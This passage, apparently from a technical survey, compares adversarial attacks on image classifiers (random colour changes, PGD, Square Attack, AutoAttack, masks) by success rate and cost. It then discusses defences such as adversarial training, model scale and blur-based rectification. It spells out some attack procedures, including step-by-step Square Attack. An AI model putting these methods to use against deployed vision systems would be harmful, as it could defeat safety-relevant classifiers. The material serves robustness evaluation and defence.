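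OTI could instead predict failures under a plain square because a square of fixed size hides a larger share of a small object. Photographs of small objects near the edge of the frame would separate this explanation from general fragility, because they have a low OTI but a central square misses the object. If the square still caused errors on these photographs more often than on photographs of large objects, general fragility would be the more likely cause.

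### One try and ten tries

Differences between images also determine how much an attacker gains from repeated tries. The table shows the share of images fooled by a random colour change that works 20% of the time on average, in three cases. In the first, each image has a 20% chance of being fooled. In the second, the change always works on a fifth of the images and never on the rest. In the third, mixed case, the chance is 60% for three images in ten, 10% for two in ten and zero for the other half.

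| Tries per image | Same chance for every image | Always or never | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 20% | 29% |
| 10 | 89% | 20% | 43% |
| 100 | 100% | 20% | 50% |

The average success rate for one try is the same in all three cases, so we can't use it to predict the rest of the table. With two independent tries on each image, the share of images fooled both times is 4% in the first case, 20% in the second and 11% in the third.

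Repeated tries also make it possible to estimate how much of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between images. If p is an image's chance of being fooled on one try, the variance of a single outcome is the variance of p between images plus the average of p(1 − p), which comes from the randomness of each try. In the channel-mixing tests on VGG16, the total variance for correctly classified images is about 0.15. The random part is about 0.09, estimated from the spread between the 30 runs with new weights for each image and assuming that images mislabelled from the start stayed wrong. Differences between images would then account for roughly 40% of the variation, and the random weights for the rest. With only 30 runs, the true share due to images could easily be between 25% and 55%. That share includes the effect of every lasting difference between images, such as their colours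 as well as their margins.

To split that share further, researchers would need to publish results for each image, as PatchMap does for patch positions. A useful record would list the image's correct class, its original label and margin, and the label and margin after each of a fixed set of changes, with the size of each change. Every image should go through the whole set, as in the proposed test with 100 hue angles. With 100 tries, the standard error of the attack's success rate on an image is at most 5 percentage points. If all 100 tries fail, the true rate could still be up to about 3%. Each try's label and margin take about 6 bytes to store, so 100 tries on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs would take about 30 megabytes.

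Results for two attacks on the same photographs would show how much the sets of images that fool the network overlap. Suppose that, among images with margins between 2 and 3, one fixed hue shift fools the network on 20% and one fixed square fools it on 30%. If the failures were unrelated, about 6% of the images would fail under both attacks. If 15% did, that would mean that the same images tend to fail under both for reasons that the margin doesn't capture, such as a steep slope.

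## Success rate and cost compared with gradient-based attacks

Published success rates for colour changes, plain squares and gradient-based attacks usually come from different experiments, so differences between the rates can be due more to the experimental setups than to the attacks. A fair comparison tests every attack on the same network and the same photographs, all of which the network classified correctly before the attack. It also requires reporting how much each attack may change an image, how many tries it gets and how much computation those tries take.

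### What each attack costs

A query takes one forward pass through the network. A step of PGD also needs a backward pass to compute the gradient. This backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because the attack needs gradients for the image but not for the network's weights. One step of PGD therefore takes about as much computation as two queries.

| Attack | Forward passes per image | Backward passes per image | Total, in forward passes |
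|---|---|---|---|
| One random colour change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of N random colour changes | up to N | 0 | up to N |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PGD, k steps | k | k | 2k |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Learned textured patches | about 1,000 | 0 | about 1,000 |
| Learned plain rectangles | about 9,700 | 0 | about 9,700 |
| Random walk with plain rectangles | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The first, third, fourth and fifth rows leave out the final run that checks the label. The last three rows come from Yang and colleagues' untargeted tests of ResNet-50.

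Searching without gradients can take far more compute than PGD. A hue search that uses all 1,000 tries on an image takes the same compute as 500 steps of PGD, and the learned rectangles take the same as 4,850 steps. However, the rectangle searches continued after the first wrong label. The random walk always used its full 10,000 queries and kept the best result, and the learned version ran until its reward stopped improving. Much of the compute therefore went into making the rectangles smaller, and finding the first wrong label probably took far fewer queries.

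The figure for textured patches excludes the computation needed to make the dictionary of textures. Yang and colleagues made 30 textures for each of 1,000 classes and optimised each texture for 10,000 steps. That comes to 300 million steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through part of VGG19. Averaged over the 1,000 photographs in their test, this is 300,000 steps per photograph, but an attacker can reuse the dictionary on any number of photographs. An attacker interested in one target class needs only 30 textures, which take 300,000 steps in total.

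The average number of queries can also be misleading if it leaves out failed attacks. Suppose a search with a limit of 1,000 queries per image succeeds on 90% of images after 20 queries each and reaches the limit on the rest. The average is 20 queries over the successes but 118 over all the images.

However cheap PGD is, an attacker without the network's weights can't use it.

### Why gradients save so much work

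Suppose an image has only four values, and the margin's gradients with respect to them are +3, −2, +1 and −1.5. Lowering all four by the same small amount lowers the margin by 3 − 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 per unit. A sign step, as in FGSM, lowers the first and third values and raises the other two, which lowers the margin by 3 + 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 7.5 per unit.

The uniform shift and the sign step move every value equally far, so their L∞ and L2 distances are the same, but the sign step reduces the margin 15 times as much. If the gradients stay constant, the sign step has to move each value by 0.23 to eliminate a margin of 1.7. The uniform shift would have to move each value by 3.4, more than three times the whole brightness scale.

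An attacker without gradients could try all 16 ways of choosing the four signs, but a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and so 2^150,528 possible sign patterns. One backward pass gives all 150,528 signs. A query gives only one margin, so an attacker using queries would have to change each value separately and run the network 150,528 times to get the same information. That takes about as much computation as 75,000 steps of PGD.

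Simple attacks keep the search manageable by varying only a few numbers, such as one hue angle, nine mixing weights or 12 rectangle coordinates. However, even the most damaging change possible within these limits may be much weaker than a gradient-sign step of the same size.

### Why colour changes can beat random noise

A uniform shift can change the margin less than random noise does. In the four-value example, random signs typically change the margin by about 4 per unit, up or down, which is eight times the effect of the uniform shift. On real photographs, though, random noise rarely works.

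Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, used gradients to search for a small change to each ImageNet photograph that would alter its label. They then tried 2,000 random changes on the same photograph, up to ten times as large in Euclidean length as the gradient-based change. Among the photographs on which the gradient-based attack succeeded, at least one of the 2,000 random changes also succeeded on only 2.5% for ResNet50 and 1.4% for VGG19.

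The paper also proves a limit for a simple case in which a flat boundary separates the correct label from a wrong one. If the boundary lies at a distance d from the image, and the random change comes from a ball of radius r, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

½ × (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2),

where n is the number of values in the image. When r is ten times d, the limit is about 1 in 10 million for a CIFAR-10 image and about 1 in 10^329 for a 224 by 224 photograph. A random change spreads its length over n directions, and only one of them leads straight to the boundary.

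Real networks don't follow this formula closely. In tests on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, 2,000 random changes of the same relative size typically succeeded on about 41% of the images on which the gradient-based attack worked, while the formula allows at most 0.02%. This may be because the boundary curves or because the gradient-based attack overestimated the distance to it. Still, random changes worked far less often on the larger images, as the formula predicts.

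A colour change can do better than random noise because it moves a whole channel in the same direction. Suppose all the gradients in a 224 by 224 photograph have the same size, and 70% of the green ones are positive. Lowering green everywhere then has a cosine similarity of 0.23 with the direction that lowers the margin fastest. For random noise the figure is typically 1/√150,528, or 0.0026, so the green shift is about 90 times as effective as noise of the same length. Gradients within a channel probably agree like this when the network uses an object's overall colour to classify it, as VGG16 seems to do for oranges. They are less likely to agree when the network relies on edges.

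Colour changes also gain more from repeated tries than random noise does. Nearly all random noise of a given length has an alignment close to zero, so another draw is much like the last one. But changing the mixing weights of a colour change can matter a lot. VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88% with one set of weights and 54% with another.

### Square Attack

Random search becomes much more efficient when it changes groups of neighbouring pixels together. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, used this to build an attack that needs the network's scores but not its gradients. Its L∞ version limits the change to any pixel value to ε and works as follows:

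1. Cover the photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by ε, choosing the direction at random.
2. Pick a random square region. For each colour channel, choose a direction at random and set the change throughout the region to +ε or −ε.
3. Run the network. If the margin is smaller than before, keep the new square. Otherwise, undo it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with gradually smaller squares until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

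On a 224 by 224 photograph, the first squares have sides of 50 pixels. In a search of 10,000 queries, the sides shrink to 3 pixels for the last 2,000.

Despite its name, Square Attack adds a faint pattern to the whole image rather than pasting a plain square over it. With ε = 0.05, it can change a value of 0.50 only to 0.45 or 0.55, so the photograph stays visible beneath the pattern. A black square hides part of the photograph and leaves the rest unchanged.

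Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The query counts cover only successful attacks on photographs that the network had classified correctly.

| Network | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

The average attack on ResNet-50 takes about as much computation as 36 steps of PGD, so a search without gradients can be efficient if its guesses are good. On VGG-16, the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the photographs, before the search began.

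In the same paper, the number of queries depended on how the change was arranged. On ResNet-50, the search took an average of 401 queries when each step changed scattered pixels, with a separate random sign for every value. Grouping the same number of pixels into a square reduced the average to 153, and giving each colour channel a single sign throughout the square reduced it to 73. All three tests used the same network, photographs and limit on each value.

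The paper's explanation is based on the filters in a convolutional network's first layer. A filter responds most strongly to a change that covers its whole window, and a square contains more complete windows than any other shape of the same area. For example, a square of 50 by 50 pixels contains 1,936 complete windows of 7 by 7 pixels, while a rectangle of 25 by 100 pixels contains 1,786. This advantage is modest, and so was the measured difference in queries. Rectangles took an average of 93, compared with 73 for squares.

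Square Attack can succeed where PGD fails because of gradient masking, a problem in which a network's scores are nearly flat around an image or its gradients point in unhelpful directions. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested such a network on handwritten digits with a Euclidean limit of 2.0. One run of PGD reduced accuracy to 79.6%, and repeating PGD from 100 random starting points reduced it to 59.8%. A single run of Square Attack, with up to 10,000 queries, reduced it to 16.7%.

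### The baselines that channel mixing beat

Kantipudi and colleagues report that random channel mixing fooled networks more often than an "adversarial attack" did. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its mixing results are for the version that draws new weights for each image.

| Images and network | Unaltered | One-pixel attack | "Adversarial attack" | Channel mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
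| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.58 | 92.81 | 82.61 | 75.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet56 | 91.44 | 89.40 | 79.78 | 77.58 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 92.72 | 92.21 | 67.43 | 56.46 |
| Caltech256, VGG19 | 50.42 | 50.43 | 48.11 | 28.01 |
| Caltech256, ResNet18 | 66.73 | 66.64 | 64.69 | 41.58 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 42.55 | 42.61 | 40.26 | 14.07 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet101 | 59.19 | 59.01 | 56.44 | 26.72 |

The paper identifies the "adversarial attack" only by citing Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced FGSM, so the attack was probably FGSM, which takes a single step. The paper does not state the limit on the size of that step, which largely determines how strong FGSM is.

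The baseline lowered accuracy by no more than 3 points on Caltech256 and TinyImageNet, which suggests that its step was very small or that the attack was ineffective. When the change to each value has a fixed limit, a sign step should have more effect on images with more pixels, yet accuracy fell much less on these larger photographs than on those in CIFAR-10. The networks also differed, so this isn't conclusive.

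The baseline's results also varied unexpectedly over 30 trials, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Plain FGSM makes the same change every time it runs on the same image and network, so some part of the procedure must have been random, such as the starting point or the choice of images.

The two attacks also differed in how far they could change the image. Mixing typically moves each channel of a mid-grey pixel by about 39 levels out of 255, and it moves vivid colours further. Without knowing the size of the FGSM step, we cannot tell whether mixing did better because its changes were better directed or because they were larger. The experiment shows that a random colour change can considerably reduce a classifier's accuracy without queries or gradients, but not that it beats a well-run gradient-based attack.

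The one-pixel attack is another weak baseline. It uses differential evolution to search for the position and colour of a single pixel. This method keeps a set of candidates, combines them into new ones and discards the less damaging ones. One pixel accounts for 3 of the 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 image and 3 of the 12,288 in a 64 by 64 image, so its share of the sum g·D is usually tiny even if its colour changes completely.

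The attack may also not have worked as intended in this experiment. In two rows of the table, accuracy rose slightly under attack, from 50.42% to 50.43% and from 42.55% to 42.61%. Accuracy can rise only if the altered pixel corrects some wrong labels, and a search that lowers the correct class's score should never do that.

### Plain rectangles against a defended network

The largest advantage for a simple attack over a gradient-based one is against an adversarially trained ResNet-152 with layers that smooth out noise inside the network. Yang and colleagues report that learned coloured rectangles lowered its accuracy from 61.6% to 0% on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They compare this with PGD, which left accuracy at 55.7% after 10 steps and 45.5% after 100.

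They took the PGD figures from Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, who built the defended network. The two attacks had different goals and different limits:

| | PGD | Plain rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A random wrong class | Any wrong label |
| Largest change to a value | 16/256 | No limit within the valid range |
| Area changed | The whole image | 0.48% on average |
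| Photographs | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost per photograph | 100 steps, or about 200 forward passes | 9,287 queries |
| Accuracy left | 45.5% | 0% |

Targeting a random class weakens PGD, because that class usually scores much lower than the highest-scoring wrong class. Xie and colleagues counted any wrong label as an error, so PGD could still succeed if another class happened to overtake the correct one, but it wasn't optimised to find the easiest error. They had also trained the network to resist this kind of attack, using targeted PGD with the same limit.

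Running PGD for longer would not have closed the gap. After 2,000 steps, which took about 4,000 forward passes, the network was still 42.6% accurate. The first 100 steps had already produced most of the reduction in accuracy that this version of PGD could achieve.

The rectangles weren't clearly a larger change than PGD's, measured by Euclidean length. An area of 0.48% in a 224 by 224 photograph is about 241 pixels, or 723 values. Changing all of those values from black to white would give a length of √723, or about 27, which is the most possible. A PGD change that moves all 150,528 values by 16/256 has a length of about 24. The two changes were similar in length, but the rectangles concentrated theirs in a small area, and the defence dealt only with small changes spread over the image.

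The tiny area reported for the defended network still needs checking, because the same kind of rectangle covered an average of 5.41% of the picture, more than ten times as much, when it fooled an ordinary ResNet-50. Yang and colleagues also measured the defended network's accuracy before the attack at 61.6%, compared with 65.3% in the original paper. A random sample of 1,000 photographs would usually differ from the full set by at most 3 percentage points, so the two groups may have prepared the images differently.

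The 0% result is good evidence that resistance to small changes at every pixel doesn't carry over to large changes in a few places. It doesn't show that searching for rectangles is more effective than following gradients. A direct test would be to run untargeted PGD on the same photographs and let it change the same 241 pixels freely. PGD would probably succeed with much less computation, because it could choose a separate colour for each pixel.

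### Gradient-based attacks on current models

Researchers now rarely rely on one run of PGD. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is the standard test on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one aiming at any wrong label and the other at particular ones. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the nearest wrong label, and the fourth is Square Attack. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail, so AutoAttack's success rate reflects the best of many tries on each image.

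Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to Square Attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested two ResNets that identify people from photographs of their faces, and limited the change to each pixel value to 0.031, or about 8/255. AutoAttack lowered their accuracy from 95.8% and 95.0% to zero. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, lowered it to 0.2% and 0% on its own, almost matching the full suite.

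The result was very different for a third network in the same study, a ResNet-152 with a defence called MID, which aims to protect the privacy of the training data. Its accuracy was 88.8% under Square Attack but only 0.9% under each of the two versions of PGD. This is the reverse of the handwritten-digit example, in which Square Attack succeeded and PGD mostly failed. A network that withstands one method may therefore be vulnerable to the other, which is a good reason to run both.

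Attacks gain less and less from additional computation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for a defended WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 86.4% on unaltered images and 60.4% under FGSM. Twenty steps of PGD lowered it to 52.7%, 100 steps to 51.1%, and AutoAttack to 48.1%. FGSM, which takes a single step, achieved about two thirds of AutoAttack's reduction.

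These results make the baseline attack in the channel-mixing paper look even weaker. The defended WideResNet kept about 70% of its original accuracy under FGSM, while the undefended VGG16 kept 88% under the "adversarial attack". An undefended network would normally lose more accuracy than a defended one under similar perturbation limits.

Larger photographs are harder to defend, and researchers usually test them with a smaller limit. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested defended ImageNet networks on 1,000 photographs with a limit of 4/255. The table shows six of these networks. The first three result columns give accuracy, and the last gives the attack success rate.

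| Network (year) | Unaltered | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B (2022) | 75.3% | 42.3% | 38.8% | 48% |
| WideResNet-50-2 (2020) | 70.5% | 43.7% | 40.0% | 43% |
| WideResNet-50-2 (2024) | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% | 39% |
| XCiT-L12 (2022) | 75.8% | 52.1% | 49.6% | 35% |
| Swin-B (2024) | 79.1% | 55.6% | 53.1% | 33% |
| ConvNeXt-S (2023) | 75.0% | 56.1% | 53.6% | 29% |

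Changes that people would barely notice made even the most resistant network in the table mislabel 29% of the photographs it had classified correctly. PGD with 100 steps found most of these errors, and AutoAttack lowered accuracy by a further 2.5 to 6 points.

Computation time still limits such tests. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ran three attacks from the suite on only a quarter of the CIFAR test images, because each adversarial example takes dozens of forward and backward passes. Its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench.

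The limit on the size of the change often matters more than the choice between strong attacks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports the accuracy of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, apparently with separate training for each limit. Accuracy was 47.0% at 8/255, 33.3% at 12/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255. Random channel mixing typically moves a mid-grey pixel by more than the largest of these limits. Its success rate is therefore not directly comparable with an AutoAttack result at 8/255, because its changes are about five times as large and it makes a single random try while AutoAttack runs a long search.

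## What training and scale change

Adversarial training usually prepares a network for changes of 4 or 8 levels out of 255, far smaller than the changes made by channel mixing or a black square. A network can therefore resist the changes it trained on and still fail when someone recolours the picture or covers part of it. Larger models and more training images protect against a wider range of changes, but they help much more with some than with others.

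### How far a training limit reaches

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. An attack, usually PGD, alters a batch of training images within a fixed limit, and the training then adjusts the network's weights so that it classifies the altered images correctly. In the linear approximation, an attack that can move every value by ε can lower the margin by at most

ε × sum of |g| over all pixels and channels.

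Training pushes the product of the limit and the sum of the gradient sizes below the margin. For the fox, with a margin of 1.7 and a limit of 8/255, the gradient sizes must add up to less than about 54.

The effect of a uniform shift of green depends instead on the signed sum of the green gradients. Suppose green accounts for a third of the total, or 18, and the gradients are all the same size. If 70% are positive, the signed sum is 0.4 × 18 = 7.2, and lowering green by 0.1 reduces the margin by 0.7. The same shift reduced the margin by 2.0 in the earlier example of an undefended network, so the training has helped against a change it never included. But lowering green by 0.24 would still change the label. The training also doesn't directly limit how many of the gradients share a sign. If 95% of the green gradients were positive, lowering green by 0.1 would reduce the margin by 1.6, nearly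 as much as before the training.

A black 50-by-50-pixel square on a mid-grey area changes each covered value by 0.5, 16 times the training limit, but covers only 5% of the picture. If the gradient sizes are spread evenly, the square can lower the margin by at most about 1.35 (54 × 0.05 × 0.5), and the fox keeps its label. If a fifth of the total gradient size lies under the square, it can lower the margin by up to 5.4. The defended ResNet-152 that failed against fitted rectangles probably had large gradients concentrated in small areas.

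### Training on recoloured images

Training on a colour change works much better against that change. Kantipudi and colleagues added channel-mixed images to the training set, which raised VGG16's accuracy on mixed CIFAR-10 images from about 76% to roughly 90%. They report that average accuracy under the attack rose by 63% across all their tests. Their figure for the original drop seems to be an average of nine relative changes. If the 63% is too, restoring every network to its accuracy on unaltered images would have required a rise of about 85%, so the training recovered roughly three quarters of the loss.

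This test was easy because the same random rule produced the training and test images. Mixing with positive weights pulls colours towards grey, so the training images had many faint tints but few vivid wrong colours, such as an orange fruit turned bright purple. A hue rotation of 120 degrees keeps colours as vivid as they were, so training on mixed images may protect less well against hue rotation, which would be simple to check.

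The same caution applies to the flower classifier that withstood switched channels, because it had already met them in training.

### Adversarial training under hue rotation

The adversarially trained network in the 2018 hue and saturation experiment mislabelled most images, but the attack could try up to 1,000 colour changes on each. The result therefore doesn't show how often such a network would mislabel images after a single colour change.

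Kihara and colleagues tested single changes in their 2026 comparison of nine ResNet-34 networks. All nine were trained on ImageNet, but in different ways. The adversarially trained network was trained on images altered by ten steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255. Another was trained on photographs with random noise added half the time.

The table covers the six networks for which the paper gives a numerical average under hue rotation. The hue column again gives the mean over the nine nonzero angles. I explain the last column, shape bias, below.

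| Training | Unaltered | Hue rotated | Drop (points) | Greyscale | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 60.5% | 13.4 | 62.5% | 0.21 |
| Random noise | 74.4% | 61.3% | 13.1 | 63.3% | 0.26 |
| Adversarial | 66.0% | 48.9% | 17.1 | 49.5% | 0.57 |
| Ordinary and stylised photographs | 72.2% | 61.2% | 11.0 | 62.5% | 0.43 |
| Labels and event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 64.9% | 4.8 | 64.6% | 0.38 |
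| Event-camera teacher only | 53.5% | 52.3% | 1.2 | 52.6% | 0.49 |

The adversarially trained network lost more accuracy than the others, though it still labelled about half the rotated photographs correctly. But it withstood fine-grained noise far better than the others. Noise near the finest scale the pixel grid can hold lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 29.6 points for the ordinary network.

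Kihara and colleagues offer two reasons for the large drop under hue rotation. PGD makes small, separate changes to pixels, while a hue rotation changes the whole picture by one rule, so training against PGD did not prepare the network for it. The training may also have made the network more dependent on colour by teaching it to ignore fine texture. A network that ignores fine texture might have broad areas where the gradient signs agree, and colour changes work best under that condition.

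The greyscale results fit the second explanation. The adversarially trained network lost 16.5 points without colour, and the ordinary one lost 11.5. However, the ordinary network also trained for longer, with 120 passes through the data instead of 50, and it used RandAugment, a set of random edits that includes colour changes. The adversarial network trained without RandAugment, which may explain some of its extra dependence on colour. Training both networks with the same random edits would show how much.

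### Relying on shape is not the same as ignoring colour

A network that recognises objects by their outline might seem safe from colour changes. Researchers measure how strongly a network prefers shape to texture with pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape, among those that follow either the shape or the texture, and it is 0.96 for people.

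To encourage a preference for shape, Kihara and colleagues trained one network on equal numbers of ordinary photographs and photographs repainted in the style of artworks, which destroys the original texture. This raised the shape bias from 0.21 to 0.43 but reduced the drop under hue rotation only from 13.4 to 11.0 points. The adversarially trained network had both the highest shape bias and the largest drop of the nine networks.

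The shape test measures whether a network relies more on outline or texture, not how much it relies on colour. A network can use the outline to recognise a round fruit and still need the colour to tell an orange from a lemon. Half the training photographs kept their normal colours, so colour remained a useful clue.

Learning from a teacher network trained without colour worked better. Kihara and colleagues used a teacher trained on recordings of the ImageNet photographs made with an event camera, which records only changes in brightness at each pixel. They trained a second network on ordinary colour photographs to predict the correct labels and match the teacher's probabilities. The second network's accuracy fell by only 4.8 points under hue rotation.

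This does not require an event camera. A teacher trained on black-and-white edge drawings produced a network that scored 71.1% on unaltered photographs and lost 5.6 points under rotation. With a greyscale teacher, the network scored 74.6% on unaltered photographs and 69.5% on greyscale ones, so it became less dependent on colour without losing accuracy. That network had also seen greyscale images during training, which made the greyscale test easier. Its results under hue rotation appear only in a graph, but they were better than the ordinary network's.

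The event-camera teacher helped less when Kihara and colleagues retrained both networks for 300 passes with a stronger recipe. The network with the teacher then scored 65.8% on photographs with rotated hues, and the one without it scored 64.0%. On unaltered photographs, the network with the teacher scored only 70.8%, compared with 75.9% for the other. It would make fewer errors overall only if at least about three quarters of the photographs had rotated hues.

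### Thirty-six models and nine kinds of change

The broadest study of the effects of scale, by Zimmerli and colleagues, covers 36 models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to about 22 billion images. None of the attacks uses gradients or searches for a change that suits the image.

Besides the random colour, contrast and brightness changes, the study covered photographs with two families of semi-transparent masks, one a pattern of circles and the other a grid of polygons. Opacity runs from 0 to 255, so at 128 the pattern supplies about half of each covered pixel's value. In a third test, the researchers cut out the main object and put it on a black or noisy background. The last two tests used existing collections, one of photographs with noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage, and one of paintings, sketches and other renditions.

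The table shows the attack success rate for each kind of change, averaged over the 36 models, with the lowest and highest rates among them. The last two rows are estimates from the relative drop in accuracy.

| Change | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hue | 13.1% | 2.1% | 33.6% |
| Random brightness | 11.5% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| Random contrast | 4.2% | 0.8% | 13.7% |
| Random saturation | 3.1% | 0.8% | 8.3% |
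| Circle masks | 49.0% | 9.5% | 90.4% |
| Polygon masks | 45.2% | 8.1% | 89.1% |
| Object on a new background | 23.0% | 10.7% | 60.5% |
| Noise, blur, weather and digital damage | 26.2% | 9.6% | 56.9% |
| Paintings, sketches and other renditions | 27.1% | 4.0% | 76.3% |

ViT-MAE has the highest figure in every row. The researchers kept its features fixed and trained only a final layer to classify ImageNet, and it scored just 52.3% on unaltered photographs. Many of its correct labels were probably correct by only a small margin, which would make it fragile under any change to the image.

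The masks were far more damaging than the colour changes. On a ResNet-50, a random hue shift succeeded on 14.6% of images and the strongest circle mask on 99.6%. The masks needed no search, and the most damaging one was usually the same for all the models in a family. An attacker who knows only the family could therefore choose an effective mask in advance.

These results don't carry over directly to a plain square. A mask adds many edges across the picture but leaves the photograph partly visible, while a black square completely hides one area. The circle family's software also offers a square pattern, but the study tested only the circles.

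### More data or a larger model

Zimmerli and colleagues averaged the success rates within each of six groups of attacks, then averaged the six results. This overall rate fell by 3.16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training images and by 13.39 points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

Larger models usually train on more images, and the correlation between the two sizes was 0.59. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both at once:

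success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters).

In this formula, ten times as much data lowers the success rate by only 0.46 points if the model stays the same size. The rest of the 3.16-point drop comes from the larger models. The two fits imply that models in this set trained on ten times as many images had about 1.6 times as many parameters, which would lower the success rate by about 2.7 points on its own.

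The DINOv2 family supports the estimate for model size. Its four models were all trained on the same 142 million selected images. The overall attack success rate falls from 32.6% for the smallest model to 10.3% for the largest, which has 50 times as many parameters. This works out to a fall of 13.1 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

The estimate for data is less convincing. Two pairs of CLIP models have nearly identical designs and similar sources of data but different numbers of images:

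| Model and data source | Images | Overall success rate | Fall per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, MetaCLIP | 400 million → 2.5 billion | 27.1% → 24.3% | 3.5 points |
| ViT-B/32, LAION | 413 million → 2 billion | 41.9% → 40.2% | 2.5 points |

Both falls are much closer to 3.16 than to 0.46. Two pairs are too few to be sure, but the joint formula may understate the benefit of more data from the same kind of source. It compares billions of loosely filtered web images with DINOv2's much smaller, carefully selected collection, so differences in data quality could hide the effect of quantity.

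The choice of training images can also make a model more resistant to one change and less resistant to another. Attacks had nearly equal overall success rates against two CLIP models of the same design, 24.0% and 24.3%. The first model trained on 2 billion images that had passed a strict quality filter, and the second on 2.5 billion selected in a different way. A random hue shift fooled the first on 10.8% of images and the second on 14.5%, but the strongest circle mask fooled the first on 87.7% and the second on 77.3%. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter removed pictures of partly hidden objects, leaving few in the first model's training data.

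The training method seemed to matter less. The average success rate was 34.3% for models trained on labelled images, 28.4% for those that learned from images without labels and 27.9% for those that learned to match images with text. Results varied so much within each group that the groups overlapped.

### Training on masks

Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned three ResNet-50s for three passes each, with a polygon mask at an opacity of 64 over half the photographs. The first network trained on only one mask, a grid of triangles in one colour scheme. The second trained on the same triangles in two colour schemes, and the third on random shapes in both schemes. After fine-tuning, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 80% to between 75% and 77%.

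Fine-tuning also protected the networks against new shapes. Masks made of five-sided and twenty-sided polygons fooled the original ResNet-50 on 38.7% and 46.8% of images, but fooled each fine-tuned network on less than 16%. Rotating the triangles by 45 degrees or changing their number made little difference. The fine-tuned networks also did nearly as well at an opacity of 128, twice the level used in training.

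Training carried over less well to new colours. The network trained on one colour scheme made more errors under the other two, and all three networks made more errors under a scheme that none of them had been trained on. The network trained on random shapes performed best when both the shape and the colours were new.

One possible reason is the same as for the camouflage patterns. Changing a mask's colours changes the contrast along its edges, but replacing a triangle with a hexagon in the same colours does not.

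Training on pictures with pasted rectangles, as in CutMix, gives similar protection against covering. It probably doesn't make a network less dependent on colour, since the visible part of each photograph keeps its normal colours.

### Comparing people with fine-tuned networks

To check that the masked photographs were still recognisable, Zimmerli and colleagues showed them to six people. Each person labelled 25 photographs at each opacity, choosing from ten clearly different classes with no time limit. The mask was a grid of hexagons, one of the most damaging in the study. The networks chose from the same ten classes but labelled the full collection. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The fine-tuned network was fine-tuned only on triangle masks.

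| Opacity | People | Original ResNet-50 | Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | DINOv2-B | CLIP ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| 64 | 97.3 | 89.3 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 96.3 | 98.2 |
| 96 | 96.0 | 52.1 | 97.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 90.0 |
| 128 | 93.3 | 26.2 | 87.2 | 86.5 | 69.1 | 59.5 |

People averaged over 93% at every opacity, so the masks left the objects recognisable. Three of the networks did slightly better than people at an opacity of 64, and the fine-tuned ResNet-50 also did slightly better at 96. People were ahead of all the networks only at 128, so the paper's figures don't support its claim that people were more robust than the models at all opacities.

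Even that lead is uncertain, because the figure for people comes from 150 answers. Its standard error is about 2 points, or more if everyone saw the same 25 photographs. The large gap between the two ResNet-50s is much firmer evidence. They have the same design, and three passes of fine-tuning on triangles raised accuracy under the strongest hexagon mask from 26% to 87%.

### Repairing an image before classifying it

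A defender can also leave the network unchanged and repair suspicious images as they arrive. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose such a defence for CLIP in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*. It relies on a low-pass filter, which blurs an image, removing fine detail but keeping broad areas of light and colour.

They first blurred 1,000 ImageNet photographs by increasing amounts and measured how far CLIP's internal representation moved. The representation changed gradually for unaltered photographs and those with random noise, but abruptly for images altered by PGD or AutoAttack, even when the attack had changed each pixel value by only 1/255. These attacks depend on fine detail, which the blur removes.

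The defence uses this difference in four steps:

1. Blur the incoming image.
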